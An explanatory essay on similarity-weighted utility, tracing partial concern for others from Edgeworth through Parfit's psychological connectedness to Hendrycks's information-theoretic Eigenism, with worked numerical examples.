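# Similarity-Weighted Utility: Valuing Other Agents by How Far Their Minds Resemble One's Own

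## What it means to weight the welfare of others by similarity

Similarity-weighted utility is a way of ranking outcomes in which an agent counts the welfare of other beings, giving more weight to those whose minds are more like its own. A close copy of the agent would count for almost as much as the agent itself, a human stranger for less, and a mind that shares almost nothing with the agent for very little. The idea falls between two older views in ethics, the egoist view that an agent has reason to pursue only its own good and the utilitarian view that everyone's good counts equally.

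Welfare and utility are easy to confuse. Welfare is how well a being's life or experience goes for that being. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in (pleasure, satisfied desires, goods such as friendship and knowledge), but the arithmetic below works with any of these answers. A utility function represents an agent's preferences with numbers, giving a higher number to whatever the agent would choose over the alternatives. A father who skips dinner so that his daughter can eat has less welfare that evening than if he had eaten, but higher utility, because he preferred that she eat.

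### The weighted sum

Write x_j for the welfare of a being j, and s_ij for the weight that an agent i gives to that welfare. The agent then prefers whichever outcome has the highest value of

U_i = Σ_j s_ij x_j

where the sum runs over every being that has welfare, i included. By convention the agent's weight on itself, s_ii, is 1. This costs almost nothing in generality, because only the ratios between weights affect choices: doubling all of them leaves every preference as it was. A weight of 1/2 on someone else means that the agent is indifferent between one unit of welfare for itself and two units for that person.

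If all the weights on others are 0, the sum reduces to x_i, which is egoism. If they are all 1, it becomes everyone's total welfare, which a utilitarian maximises. Hendrycks (2026) describes the same two extremes in *Eigenism* for his own formula, in which the weight is the share of an agent's identity-making information that another being carries. At the utilitarian extreme, it doesn't matter who ranks the outcomes, since everyone adds up the same total. With weights in between, two agents can agree on every fact about an outcome and still rank it differently, because each gives itself full weight and weights others by their similarity to itself.

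Economists considered giving partial weight to the welfare of others long before anyone connected that weight to the similarity of minds. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had divided the pursuit of happiness into an egoistic and a universal kind. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, objected that there could be any number of "impure" methods between them, in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". In a footnote he described two bargainers who each maximise their own utility plus the other's times a "coefficient of effective sympathy". In the notation used here, one maximises x_1 + s_12 x_2 and the other x_2 + s_21 x_1. Two selfish bargainers can settle on any of a range of contracts where neither can do better without the other doing worse. Edgeworth pointed out that this range narrows as sympathy grows, down to the single contract with the greatest total utility. He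 expected such sympathy in domestic dealings and perhaps one day in political ones.

Weighting others' welfare by similarity is a form of partiality, which means giving some beings' welfare extra weight because of their relation to oneself. Impartiality means giving equal welfare equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, under which calling an agent impartial makes sense only if one specifies toward which group and in what respect. Under that definition, an agent that weights others purely by mental similarity is partial between minds but can be impartial about family and nationality, because it gives a cousin and a foreigner the same weight if they resemble it to the same degree.

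Someone can give unequal weights to others' welfare and still accept that everyone matters equally from a detached standpoint. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants Sidgwick's claim that each person's good is equally important "from the point of view of the Universe" but asks whether that standpoint should dominate practical reasoning, given that each of us has a life of our own to lead. Even if partiality is permissible, that does not settle whom to favor. *The ethics of partiality* (Lange 2022), a survey of the field, describes three main justifications for partiality, which appeal to the special value of a person's projects, of personal relationships, or of the individuals concerned. Resemblance is none of these, so a defender of similarity weighting has to argue for it separately.

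### Kaarel's model

Kaarel's *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* is an informal essay on what follows if people maximise a weighted sum of this kind. Kaarel mentions that the weights could depend on genetic relatedness, distance in a network of friendships, physical distance, or mental similarity to oneself. In one example, a mother gives a weight of 1/2 to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to everyone outside the family. If all the lives at stake hold equal welfare, and if we ignore the loss to her family, she values her own life as much as the lives of ten thousand strangers, and one child's life as much as the lives of five thousand strangers.

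Weights could also come from several sources. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) calls a weighted set of principles for how to value others a "moral theory". Similarity might be one of a person's principles and kinship another.

In a footnote, Kaarel guesses that, of the options listed, complete altruism and weighting by mental similarity come closest to what people would endorse after ideal reflection. The footnote gives no argument for this guess, so the essay is better evidence that similarity weighting can be stated clearly than that anyone should adopt it.

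The weights apply to each unit of welfare, so someone can give another being a low weight and still make a large sacrifice for it when it has much more at stake. Kaarel's example is a grandfather who gives his grandchild a weight below 1 and would still die to save the child. Suppose he has 5 units of welfare ahead of him, the grandchild has 60, and his weight on the grandchild is 1/2. The child's 60 units then count for 30 to him, which is more than the 5 he would lose.

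Kaarel's main worked example concerns charity. An agent lives in a country of 10 million rich people, and 10 million poor people live outside it. Each rich person has a hundred times the wealth of each poor person. Welfare is the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to a poor person as to a rich one. The agent gives the same weight s to everyone else's welfare. If one unit is the welfare a rich person loses by giving away $100, the poor person who receives the money gains about 100 units.

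If the agent makes a private gift of $100, its utility changes by −1 + 100s. That is positive only if s is above 1/100. Now suppose the country passes a law that takes $100 from every citizen and sends it to a poor person. The agent still loses 1 unit, its 9,999,999 fellow citizens lose 1 unit each, and 10 million poor people gain 100 units each, so the change is

−1 − 9,999,999s + 1,000,000,000s

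which is positive if s is above roughly one in a billion. An agent whose weight on others lies anywhere between one in a billion and one in a hundred will vote for the aid tax and decline to make the private gift, without any inconsistency. (Kaarel's text prints this range with the inequality reversed.) The agent pays the same $100 either way, but under the law its vote moves ten million donations and its own gift moves one. Kaarel adds that taxes have costs of their own, such as government inefficiency, which could tip the balance back toward private giving.

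The example depends on the uniform weight, which matters for anyone who weights by similarity. Suppose the agent gives its fellow citizens a higher weight than the foreign poor because their minds are more like its own. The threshold for the private gift stays at 1/100, but other taxpayers' losses now count more against the tax. If the agent weights fellow citizens at 1/10, its weight on the poor must exceed about 1/1,000 before it favours the tax. At 1/2 the threshold rises to about 1/200. An agent that counts its fellow citizens as much as itself favours the tax exactly when it would favour the gift.

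Weighted caring can also lead everyone in a group to favour a choice that lowers their total welfare. In another of Kaarel's examples, two parents consider splitting the cost of an expensive toy. The toy would raise their child's welfare by 10 units and lower each parent's by 9. Each parent gives the child a weight of 1 and the other parent a weight of 0, and the child cares only about itself. Each parent's utility changes by −9 + 10 = +1, so all three are in favour, although total welfare falls by 8. This happens because the child's gain enters three utility functions, while each parent's loss enters only one. For this reason, Kaarel's social planner adds up everyone's welfare, x, rather than their utility, U. Like-minded agents who all care about the same favourite could agree to harmful deals in the same way.

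Kaarel states, leaving the proof to the reader, that if no agent cares about another more than about itself, a change that every agent accepts can lower total welfare only if at least two agents personally lose by it. To see why, suppose that only one agent loses, by an amount L. It accepts the change only if the others' gains, each multiplied by the weight it gives them, add up to at least L. No weight is above 1, so the unweighted gains also add up to at least L, and total welfare cannot fall.

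### Caring for someone's own sake and caring because it pays

A shopkeeper who remembers customers' birthdays may want them to be happy, or may want them to come back. The weight s_ij represents only the desire for them to be happy. Any gain the shopkeeper expects from loyal customers is already included in the sum through the shopkeeper's own welfare, x_i.

Often both motives are present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a driver who slows down near children both to avoid hurting them and to avoid being punished for reckless driving. Her fear of punishment belongs in x_i, and her concern for the children belongs in the terms for their welfare. We could tell the two apart by asking what she would do if she knew the police would never find out.

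Psychological egoists deny that anyone has the other-regarding motive. They hold that all action ultimately aims at the agent's own good, which in this notation means that every weight on others is 0. One argument for the view treats every desire as a kind of hunger, so that when I help you, I want the satisfied feeling I get afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of a parent who sets money aside so that the children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will not be there to feel satisfied, and the desire is about the children. Kaarel warns of a different mistake, about how people ought to act rather than what moves them. Someone who thinks that ethics consists only in acting on one's own preferences may confuse U_i with x_i and arrive at something like ethical egoism, the view that one ought to pursue only one's own welfare.

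Caring about others for one's own benefit, which Kaarel calls instrumental caring, can still have many of the same effects as caring about them for their own sake. It resembles a contract, possibly an unspoken one, in which each party agrees to act as if it cared about the others. Kaarel expects such arrangements to work where bargaining is easy and the parties have similar power, and to work badly between the strong and the weak or between people who live at different times, since nobody can bargain with a person born a century from now. Kaarel also concedes that the argument behind this strictly holds only for selfish agents. An agent might favour those who think as it does simply because they are easier to predict and bargain with, which would not be evidence that it weights their welfare by similarity.

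### Four jobs that similarity can do

Likeness between minds can matter to an agent's choices in four ways, and only one of them is similarity weighting in the strict sense.

Similarity can be the reason why someone's welfare counts. It then determines s_ij, so even if the agent knows that two beings would suffer equally, the one more like the agent counts for more. Hendrycks's critics also read him this way. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* describes his core claim as the view that moral concern should vary with similarity. This means similarity to the agent, which other moral arguments from similarity don't rely on. Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts approaches that start from self-concern and model others on oneself with an approach that starts from concern for people nearby. On the second approach, if you would care for a child near you, you should also care for children far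 away, because the distant child is like the nearby one. Neither child has to be like you.

Similarity can also be evidence that a being has welfare. We infer that a burned dog is in pain because it yelps and pulls away and because its nerves resemble ours. If scientists established by other means that octopuses feel pain, the differences between octopuses and humans would no longer be a reason to doubt it. But someone who uses similarity as the moral weight itself would still give an octopus's welfare less weight because of those differences, however certain its pain became.

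A separate question is how much welfare a being has. Edgeworth adopted the psychologist Alexander Bain's rule, "Accept identical objective marks as showing identical subjective states." Under this rule, if two people show the same outward signs of pleasure, we should assume they feel the same amount. The rule is more reliable the more alike the two people are. Edgeworth also thought that individuals differ in their capacity for pleasure, or how much pleasure they get from the same resources. In *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, Baccini (2025) describes how Edgeworth built this capacity into his model of the individual. A greater capacity increases x_j but gives no reason to change s_ij.

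In practice it is hard to tell s and x apart, because the agent's choices depend only on their product. Someone who thinks that a bee has a tenth of a human's welfare at stake, and counts it in full, will treat bees the same way as someone who thinks that a bee has as much at stake as a human but counts it at a tenth. Discovering that bees have rich experiences should change the first person's behaviour, but need not change the second's. Kaarel values a typical human experience at ten or more times a bee's, and holds that this difference belongs entirely in x, with no further multiplier for intelligence or level of consciousness. Lowering x because a bee's mind is simple, and then lowering s for the same reason, discounts the bee twice.

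Finally, another agent's likeness to oneself can be evidence about what it will choose. Suppose that two egoists can each give up 1 unit of welfare to give the other 3. Helping brings the helper no direct gain, but if the two reason alike, each may treat its own choice as a sign of the other's. Let p be the probability that the other makes the same choice. Helping then has an expected value of 3p − 1 and refusing has an expected value of 3(1 − p), so helping is better when p is above 2/3. Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should reason this way when its choice has no causal influence on the other's. Those who accept this reasoning call it superrationality, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* derives from it the rule that an agent should benefit the value systems of other superrational cooperators when it can help them considerably while giving up little. An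 agent could follow that rule while giving everyone else's welfare a weight of 0. The rule also relies on a different kind of likeness, because the cooperators have to make decisions in the same way but may want quite different things.

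## Psychological connectedness: from concern for one's future to concern for others

The main philosophical argument for weighting other people by their mental ties to oneself begins with the concern people have for their own future. A woman of thirty who pays into a pension gives up money for the sake of a woman of seventy, who will have forgotten most of what occupies her now and may disagree with her about politics and religion. Most people think that she has a special reason to look after that older woman. If the reason lies in the psychological ties between the two, and if weaker ties of the same kind link her to other people, then she seems to have a weaker reason of the same kind to look after those people too. The argument has five steps:

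1. What matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity.
2. Connectedness comes in degrees.
3. Rational concern for a future self should follow those degrees.
4. Connectedness also holds between different persons.
5. So concern for other persons should follow its degrees too.

Parfit (1984) argued for the first two premises in *Reasons and Persons* and defended a cautious form of the third. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) made the third central to his account of why death is bad. Brink (1997) argued for the fourth in *Self-Love and Altruism*, as he had in a 1990 paper. None of them defended the whole argument, and Parfit used its opening steps to support impartiality.

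### What matters in survival

Parfit held that a person's existence just involves a brain and body and a series of related physical and mental events. He compared people to nations. A nation exists when citizens live together on a territory and act together in certain ways, and no further entity has to exist. If he is right, facts about survival are just facts about how earlier and later states relate to each other.

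Psychological connectedness is the holding of direct psychological relations over time. Parfit (1973) gave as examples the relations between an experience and a memory of it, between an intention and the later action, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Continuity is the holding of a chain of such relations. Someone who can't remember a certain day in her childhood has no connection of memory to that day, but she may have continuity of memory with it through the days in between. *Reasons and Persons* adds that connectedness is strong if the number of direct connections over each day is at least half the number in most actual lives, and defines continuity as overlapping strands of strong connectedness.

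Bishop Butler objected that memory can't make someone the same person as before, because people can remember only their own experiences, so memory already presupposes identity. Parfit answered with a wider concept, quasi-memory. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on it in the right way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw it. She is still Jane, with a few links to Paul's past. Quasi-memory avoids the circularity, and the example shows that the kind of link that ties us to our own pasts could also run between two people.

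Fission is the case that persuaded many philosophers that these links matter more than identity. In this thought experiment, surgeons divide a patient's brain and transplant each half into a new body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. (Brink cites clinical evidence that cutting the nerves between the hemispheres can produce two spheres of consciousness, although both halves seem to depend on a brain stem that nobody could divide.) If only one half had survived, she would have survived with it. When both survive, they can't both be her, since they are two people and she is one, and neither has a better claim to be her. Yet her relation to each is the same as if the other half had died, and it would be odd for her to regard a second success as equivalent to death. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological relation, not identity, whatever the relation's cause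 and even when one person has it to two others.

### How far concern should fade

Let r be how strongly a person is psychologically connected to herself at some later time, with r = 1 as the normal strength over a day. If concern should be proportional to connectedness, she should now count a gain of x at that later time as r times x.

Parfit claimed only that such a discount can be rational, because connectedness is one of two grounds for special concern about one's future and is nearly always weaker over long periods. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, rejects the discount but points out that its defenders should say it is required. If concern should be proportional to the relations that matter, it is a mistake to care as much about a barely connected later self as about tomorrow's self. Deriving weights on other people depends on this stronger claim, because an optional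 discount wouldn't determine any weights.

The discount applies to weak connectedness, not to distance in time itself, and it need not make people reckless. Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, describes someone who could gain one unit of happiness now at the cost of 100 units of grief much later. With a discount of 20 percent, the grief still counts for 80, so she should refuse. Butler and Richard Swinburne thought that without a deeper fact of identity, we would have no reason to care about our futures at all. Parfit (1982) called these claims "too strong". A person can surely value the continuation of her memories and projects without believing that she has a soul.

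McMahan uses his version to compare deaths. Someone's time-relative interest in a future good is the size of the good multiplied by r, which is lower when the ties between the person now and the person who would enjoy the good are weaker. Suppose a newborn who dies loses 80 units of welfare and a twenty-year-old who dies loses 60. If r is 0.1 for the newborn, who has hardly any mental ties to the adult it would become, and 0.8 for the twenty-year-old, then the newborn's present interest in living is 8 and the twenty-year-old's is 48. This explains why many people think the twenty-year-old's death is worse for its victim. But the ties McMahan counts include the physical and functional continuity of the brain. Since no two people share a brain, someone can accept his account of self-concern and deny that it extends to a spouse or a friend.

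One of Brink's three objections to the discount concerns self-improvement. A neo-Nazi who could become tolerant would end up a very different man. If thorough change weakens connectedness, then the more thorough the change would be, the less prudential reason he has to make it, which seems absurd. Brink's own view that people stay connected through changes they help to bring about offers a way to answer this. If the man reasons his way out of his hatred, his earlier thoughts cause his later character, so a discount for weak causal links would hardly reduce his reason to change. The objection is much stronger against a discount for lack of resemblance.

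His second objection is that identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and connectedness isn't, so an account of identity has to use continuity. Continuity can hold across a whole life even when few direct links join its beginning and end. This seems right about identity, but a defender of the discount has already denied that identity is what matters, and can hold that the direct links justify concern for one's future.

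The third objection is that all the periods of a life are equally parts of it, so the person whose life it is should care about them equally. Parfit replied that a cousin and a child are equally relatives, yet the cousin has a weaker claim to one's estate. Brink answers that the right comparison is with property that belongs to the whole family, which its members should share equally. They disagree about who is choosing. The discount makes sense if the chooser is the person at this moment, but not if it is the person over a whole life. Brink argues for the whole life because a momentary self doesn't last long enough to act or to receive anything in return for a sacrifice, and longer segments overlap so much that any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them. Anyone who writes down U_i has to take a side, because i could stand for an agent now or over its whole existence.

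### When one person becomes two

In fission the patient has two future selves, each as closely connected to her as she normally is to herself the next day. If connectedness alone fixes the weights, both twins get a weight of 1. Two lives of 40 units each then count for 80, twice as much as ordinary survival with 40, so she has reason to pay for the operation. She could instead give each twin a weight of 1/2. But then the existence of one twin halves her concern for the other without changing her relation to the other. If one twin would have 60 units and the other 20, the pair counts for 40. If the twin with 20 never wakes up, the survivor gets the full weight and counts for 60, so she should hope for that death even though the second life would have been worth living.

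Other reasons can hide what someone thinks about such a choice. The patient might welcome fission because two people could do more good than one, or because her children would have two mothers. Ross addresses this difficulty for self-interest in general in *Any Way You Slice It*. Few people accept that one should always prefer the outcome in which one fares best, since total utility or ties to particular people can favor a different outcome. Ross defines a person's kin as everyone in their extended family, including the person, and their kith as everyone with whom they have ever interacted. He uses these two groups to formulate a much weaker self-interest view that avoids both conflicts.

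We can take the same precautions with fission. Suppose the patient's choice affects nobody she has ever met. If she stays whole, she will have 40 units of welfare and a distant stranger will have 10. If she divides, each twin will have 25 and the stranger will have 0. Total welfare is 50 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. If we ignore her very small weight on the stranger, staying whole is worth 40 to her, while dividing is worth 50 if each twin gets full weight and 25 if the twins share that weight. She can't apply even a weak principle of self-interest until she has decided how much of each twin's welfare counts as hers. Knowing how connected she is to each twin doesn't settle this, because her connectedness is the same under both rules. Brink is unsure whether it matters that continuity takes a unique, non-branching form, and adds that if it does, identity has some value of its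 own.

Experiments on ordinary judgement also don't settle this. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, describe an earlier study in which people imagined splitting into two copies and divided $100,000 between them. Most divided it evenly, which fits weights of 1 and 1 as well as 1/2 and 1/2, because the best division depends only on the ratio of the weights. In De Freitas and Rips's own experiments, most participants identified with a single individual when they had any reason to favour one over the other. Participants who imagined splitting in two also said they couldn't picture both perspectives at once. People may well think of themselves as single, but that doesn't show that being single has any value.

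### A spouse, a pupil, a stranger and a duplicate

Fission is the clearest example of connectedness between different persons. The patient is not identical to either twin, but she still seems to have strong reason to care about both. Extending connectedness to ordinary relationships is a much larger step, which Brink takes by defining it broadly. On his definition, two persons are psychologically connected insofar as the beliefs, intentions and actions of one influence those of the other. In his 1997 paper he concludes that continuity holds between people as well as within a life, and that the two cases differ at most in degree.

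The cases below separate causal connectedness from mere resemblance.

| Other person | Causal links to oneself | Resemblance to oneself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spouse of thirty years | Many, in both directions | Partial |
| A former pupil | Some, mostly from teacher to pupil | In the matters taught |
| A stranger who happens to think alike | None | High |
| A duplicate that formed by chance | None | Complete |

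Spouses change each other's opinions, often carry out each other's plans, and share memories. Dufner gives the example of two friends who both remember missing the train to a wedding and joking about it afterwards, though neither remembers the other's private thoughts at the time. But hardly any marriage would reach Parfit's threshold for continuity, which is half the connections that hold over each day in a normal life. Parfit said explicitly that a few links, such as those between Jane and Paul, do not count under his criterion. So a defender of the argument has to lower the threshold for continuity between people or rely on direct connectedness alone.

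Influence may also be too easily established to justify concern on its own. A general who spends a war anticipating an enemy commander's plans forms intentions that depend on the commander's, but we would not infer that he has a self-interested reason to want the commander to flourish. Sauchelli (2022), in *Metaphysical Egoism and Personal Identity*, rejects views like Brink's because they rest on an implausible notion of a psychological connection. Dufner partly addresses the problem by arguing that people selectively endorse the influence of those who have helped them, and that this influence becomes part of their own development. That would exclude the enemy commander, but it makes concern depend on endorsement as well as on causal links.

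Influence runs mainly from the teacher to the pupil. The teacher's arguments persist in the pupil's thinking, much as a person's present convictions persist in her later self, so the teacher has the kind of reason to care about the pupil that people have to care about their own futures. Whether the pupil has an equal reason to care about the teacher depends on whether ties to the past count as much as ties to the future. If they don't, s_ij and s_ji will differ. Causal ties can also be strong where there is very little resemblance. Brink notes that parents' decisions, plans and actions shape a newborn's existence and condition, and he counts these as grounds for concern about the child, even though almost nothing in its mind resembles theirs.

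A stranger who thinks as one does has the opposite profile. *Selfism and Partiality*, an informal forum essay, points out that by the time a man of twenty reaches sixty, someone else may resemble his younger self more than he does. Its author infers that favouring one's own later self is unjustified discrimination, though he concedes in the discussion that one's later selves will very probably be more similar to one's present self than anyone else is. A commenter replied that similarity is not all that ties people to their future selves, because their own experiences cause the changes in them and can lead them to change their minds voluntarily. On that view, the stranger gets no extra weight, however similar he is.

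A duplicate that formed by chance on a distant planet would love the same people as the original and want to finish the same half-written book. It would also seem to remember the original's childhood, but these wouldn't be quasi-memories, because nothing in that childhood caused them. Parfit said that the relation matters "with any cause", and he meant to include unusual causes, such as a machine that scans a traveller and builds a replica on Mars. The chance duplicate, however, has no causal link to the original at all. If its welfare should still count for more than a stranger's, resemblance has to be the reason. The twins in the fission case are in a similar position once they wake up, because neither one's thoughts now cause the other's, and only a common past and a close resemblance connect them.

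Parfit and Brink therefore need causal connectedness, and Brink says explicitly that psychological change and dissimilarity don't by themselves reduce it. He disagrees with Aristotle, holding that concern for someone's own sake requires neither similarity nor a fixed character. McMahan needs the continuity of a brain. Dufner draws on both similarity and causal influence, but she says that concern for people close to us rests partly on causal facts about the past, and she would restrict the relevant relations to those with a normal cause. None of these arguments yet supports giving extra weight to a mind merely because it is similar. Hendrycks, who extends Parfit's claim about degrees to AIs, needs a further reason for weights that measure likeness without causal links.

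### The separateness of persons

Even strong ties to another person may not make that person's good a part of one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the underlying thought that trading losses against gains within a life affects one person, while trading them across lives wrongly ignores the difference between people. Robert Nozick put the point in terms of compensation. Someone who endures the dentist's drill gets healthy teeth in return. If she endures it so that her husband can have healthy teeth, she gets nothing back, and no larger entity both suffers the pain and enjoys the benefit.

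Brink replies that separateness comes in degrees. He argues that psychological continuity explains why a later benefit compensates a person for an earlier sacrifice, and that a weaker form of it holds between her and her husband, so his healthy teeth partly compensate her. But this is in tension with his defence of equal concern for all parts of one's own life. Dufner observes that Brink discounts benefits to other people but never benefits to later parts of one's own life. Brink could say that continuity, unlike connectedness, stays high across a whole life and is much lower between spouses. If he says instead that a distant later self gets full weight because it belongs to the same person, then compensation depends on being the same person, and the husband's healthy teeth don't compensate her.

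Parfit accepted that we are different people with different lives to lead, but he thought this truth less deep than most people suppose, and he used that against egoism. In his example, we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a young child, either for the child's own greater benefit in adult life or for a similar benefit to someone else, such as a younger brother. Most people think the hardship is easier to justify if the child will benefit. Who benefits matters less if the child has only weak ties to the adult he will become. Parfit saw that one can respond by finding both hardships unfair, which extends principles of fair distribution to the stages of a single life, or by finding neither unfair, as a utilitarian would. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, counts the denial that separateness is important among the main conclusions Parfit drew for moral theory.

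So the same start leads one way to a gradient of concern and the other way to impartiality. A small change to the weights shows how both are possible. Suppose that an agent gives everyone's welfare a basic moral weight m and adds something for connectedness:

s_ij = m + k r_ij

with m + k = 1, so that its weight on itself now is still 1. If m is 0, concern follows connectedness and nothing else. If k is 0, all welfare counts equally. Learning that r is low between oneself today and oneself in forty years brings the weight on that later self closer to the weight on a stranger, whatever the value of m. The five steps concern only the extra weight that connectedness adds, and they give no reason to set m at 0. Someone could accept them all and still give each stranger a weight of 0.9. *The Just Soul (2014)* goes further toward impartiality. It argues that if personal identity isn't what matters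 in morality, then physical, psychological and narrative continuity aren't what matters either, which removes connectedness as a ground for moral partiality.

### What remains of self-interest

Dufner asks how much of ordinary self-interest survives if ties to one's own future fade and ties to others count. In her example, someone could cheat a much-loved brother out of household items that their parents will leave in a few decades. An egoist may insist that "I will get" the inheritance, however much I change, and that this outweighs everything else. Dufner replies that anyone explaining what makes the future owner "me" will probably appeal to psychological relations again. She grants that some memories have a character that only the person who has them can know, but these memories also fade, so they can justify self-preference only for a limited period.

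She then considers three ways the fading ties within a life could compare with the ties between people. First, they could become equally strong. A man of 45 might then rationally prefer benefits to himself within about 25 years, but give benefits to himself at 85 no more weight than benefits to his wife today. Second, the ties to his own future could always stay a little stronger, so that he should choose a benefit to his wife only if it is larger. Third, ties to others could sometimes become stronger, which Dufner thinks is defensible in a few cases. If the man gives a weight of 0.2 to himself at 85 and 0.4 to his wife now, he should prefer a benefit of 10 units for her to one of 15 for himself at 85, since hers counts for 4 and his for 3. The weights and the 25-year window are invented, and neither Dufner nor Brink supplies a scale for comparing the two kinds of tie.

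Her strongest example is late-stage Alzheimer's disease. The patient has almost no memories and can't keep an intention from one minute to the next, while a close friend today can recall years of shared experience, so the friend is much more closely connected to us psychologically. McMahan calls such patients "isolated subjects", but he thinks people have special reason to care about what will happen to them in that condition. Someone who learned that she would be in severe pain after losing her memory would probably still dread the pain as hers, and psychological connectedness alone doesn't easily explain why. Dufner doesn't deny this special concern, but she holds that a much stronger concern for someone close to us now can outweigh it. She accepts that self-interest and morality will still conflict in many other situations.

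## Connectedness as shared information: Hendrycks's Eigenism

Hendrycks uses the same unit, the bit, to measure people's ties to their own futures and to others. In *Eigenism*, he defines an agent's identity pattern as the information that makes the agent who it is, including its memories, values, traits and relationships. A carrier is any being that holds part of that information. The agent should rank outcomes by the sum Σ_j s_ij x_j, where s_ij is now carrier j's share of agent i's pattern.

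Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, devised the theory to work out what an artificial mind has reason to want. The center's newsletter *AISN #73* gives the example of an AI agent that makes a thousand identical copies of itself for a task and then shuts down 999 of them. Our usual idea of self-interest assumes one body and one continuous life, so we can't use it to decide whether that agent has lost anything. Hendrycks thinks the idea fails for humans too. Severe dementia can erase someone's memories and habits while the body lives on, and a spouse may hold years of private history that exists nowhere else. He starts from Parfit's premise that what matters in survival comes in degrees, and concludes that caring for others is a form of self-interest because the self extends into other people.

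### The properties of a good weight

Hendrycks wants the weight to be independent of hardware, so an AI moved to another computer without losing any information should keep the same weight. (McMahan, who requires the continuity of a brain, would reject the same claim about a person.) Hendrycks also wants the agent as it is now to get the greatest weight. When several carriers hold the same piece of information, each should get less weight for it, which is the redundancy penalty. As the experiences of two copies diverge, each should count for less to the other. Weights should also decay over long periods, because people forget and records are lost. The weights of all existing carriers should always add up to 1.

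The redundancy penalty is optional in Eigenism. The general theory only requires an agent to multiply welfare by connectedness, and allows different rules for calculating connectedness. One rule gives every being a weight of 1 and adds a bonus M to the weight the agent gives itself. Hendrycks offers this as an approximation of his own view and compares it with Samuel Scheffler's claim that people are permitted to give extra weight to their own projects. For his main version, he wants a rule with all six properties.

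### From overlap to credit

Claude Shannon's information theory supplies the units. The entropy of a pattern P, written H(P), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers that someone needs in order to specify it. The mutual information between P and a carrier C is the number of bits that someone would save by examining C first:

I(P; C) = H(P) − H(P | C)

where H(P | C) is the uncertainty about P that remains for someone who already knows C.

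The simplest weight would be the overlap, I(P; C) / H(P). Suppose a pattern has 10 bits and the agent holds all of them. A friend holds 6 of these bits, a stranger holds 3 of the friend's 6, and only the agent holds the other 4. The overlaps are 1 for the agent, 0.6 for the friend and 0.3 for the stranger. They add up to 1.9 rather than 1 because each shared bit counts once for every holder.

In a large population, this double counting would be severe. If each of 8 billion strangers has a 1 percent overlap with the agent through common biology and culture, their weights add up to 80 million, against the agent's 1. A thousand identical copies of the agent would each get a weight of 1. Weighting by raw overlap therefore neither conserves total weight nor penalizes redundancy.

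Hendrycks replaces it with a rule from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1951 how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Imagine that the carriers arrive one at a time, each bringing whatever they hold of the pattern. We credit each with the information that nobody before them brought, and then average over every possible order of arrival. This average is the carrier's Shapley share, φ_j, and the weight is

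s_ij = φ_j / H(P_i)

where P_i is agent i's pattern. For the 10-bit pattern, there are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Bits the agent adds | Bits the friend adds | Bits the stranger adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, friend, stranger | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent, stranger, friend | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend, agent, stranger | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Friend, stranger, agent | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Stranger, agent, friend | 7 | 0 | 3 |
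| Stranger, friend, agent | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Dividing the averages by 10 gives weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. When carriers hold exact copies of the same bits, a quicker way to get the averages is to divide each bit equally among its holders. The agent gets 4 + 3/2 + 3/3 = 6.5 bits, the friend gets 3/2 + 3/3 = 2.5, and the stranger gets 3/3 = 1.

The longer method is needed when carriers hold information only jointly. Suppose the agent has forgotten where he spent a certain summer, and two friends can work it out only by combining their recollections. Neither friend alone has any overlap with that part of his past, so raw overlap would give them no credit for it. Shapley's rule gives each of them half the credit.

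An agent's weight on itself is now 0.65 instead of the usual 1. Dividing all three weights by 0.65 would make them 1 for the agent, about 0.38 for the friend, and about 0.15 for the stranger, and would change no choice as long as the carriers stay the same. But if some outcomes add or remove carriers, the agent's weight on itself differs between outcomes, so the agent has to compare them using Hendrycks's original weights.

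The formula has the properties he wants, with one possible exception. It depends only on information, so hardware makes no difference. An agent that holds its whole pattern gets at least as much credit for each bit as anyone else, so nobody can outweigh it, although a perfect copy would equal it. But if the pattern includes things that the agent has forgotten and a spouse remembers, the spouse could in principle outweigh the agent. A copy's weight also falls as the agent diverges from it, as intended. Suppose that a copy holds all 10 bits of an agent's pattern, so that each has a weight of 0.5. If the agent then gains 10 bits of new experience, its pattern has 20 bits, of which the copy gets credit for 5, and the copy's weight falls to 0.25.

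### Credit is not resemblance

A carrier's weight can change even when neither the carrier nor the agent has changed. If the stranger in the example forgets the 3 bits he holds, the friend no longer shares credit for them with him. The friend's weight then rises from 0.25 to 0.30, although the friend is as much like the agent as before.

New relationships have the reverse effect. Suppose the agent makes a second friend and they build up 4 bits of history that nobody else holds, so the pattern grows to 14 bits. The first friend still has credit for 2.5 bits, but their weight falls to about 0.18. The ratio of that weight to the agent's weight on itself also falls, from 0.38 to 0.29. Conservation forces this result, but it fits family life badly, because parents who have a second child don't usually conclude that they have less reason to care about the first.

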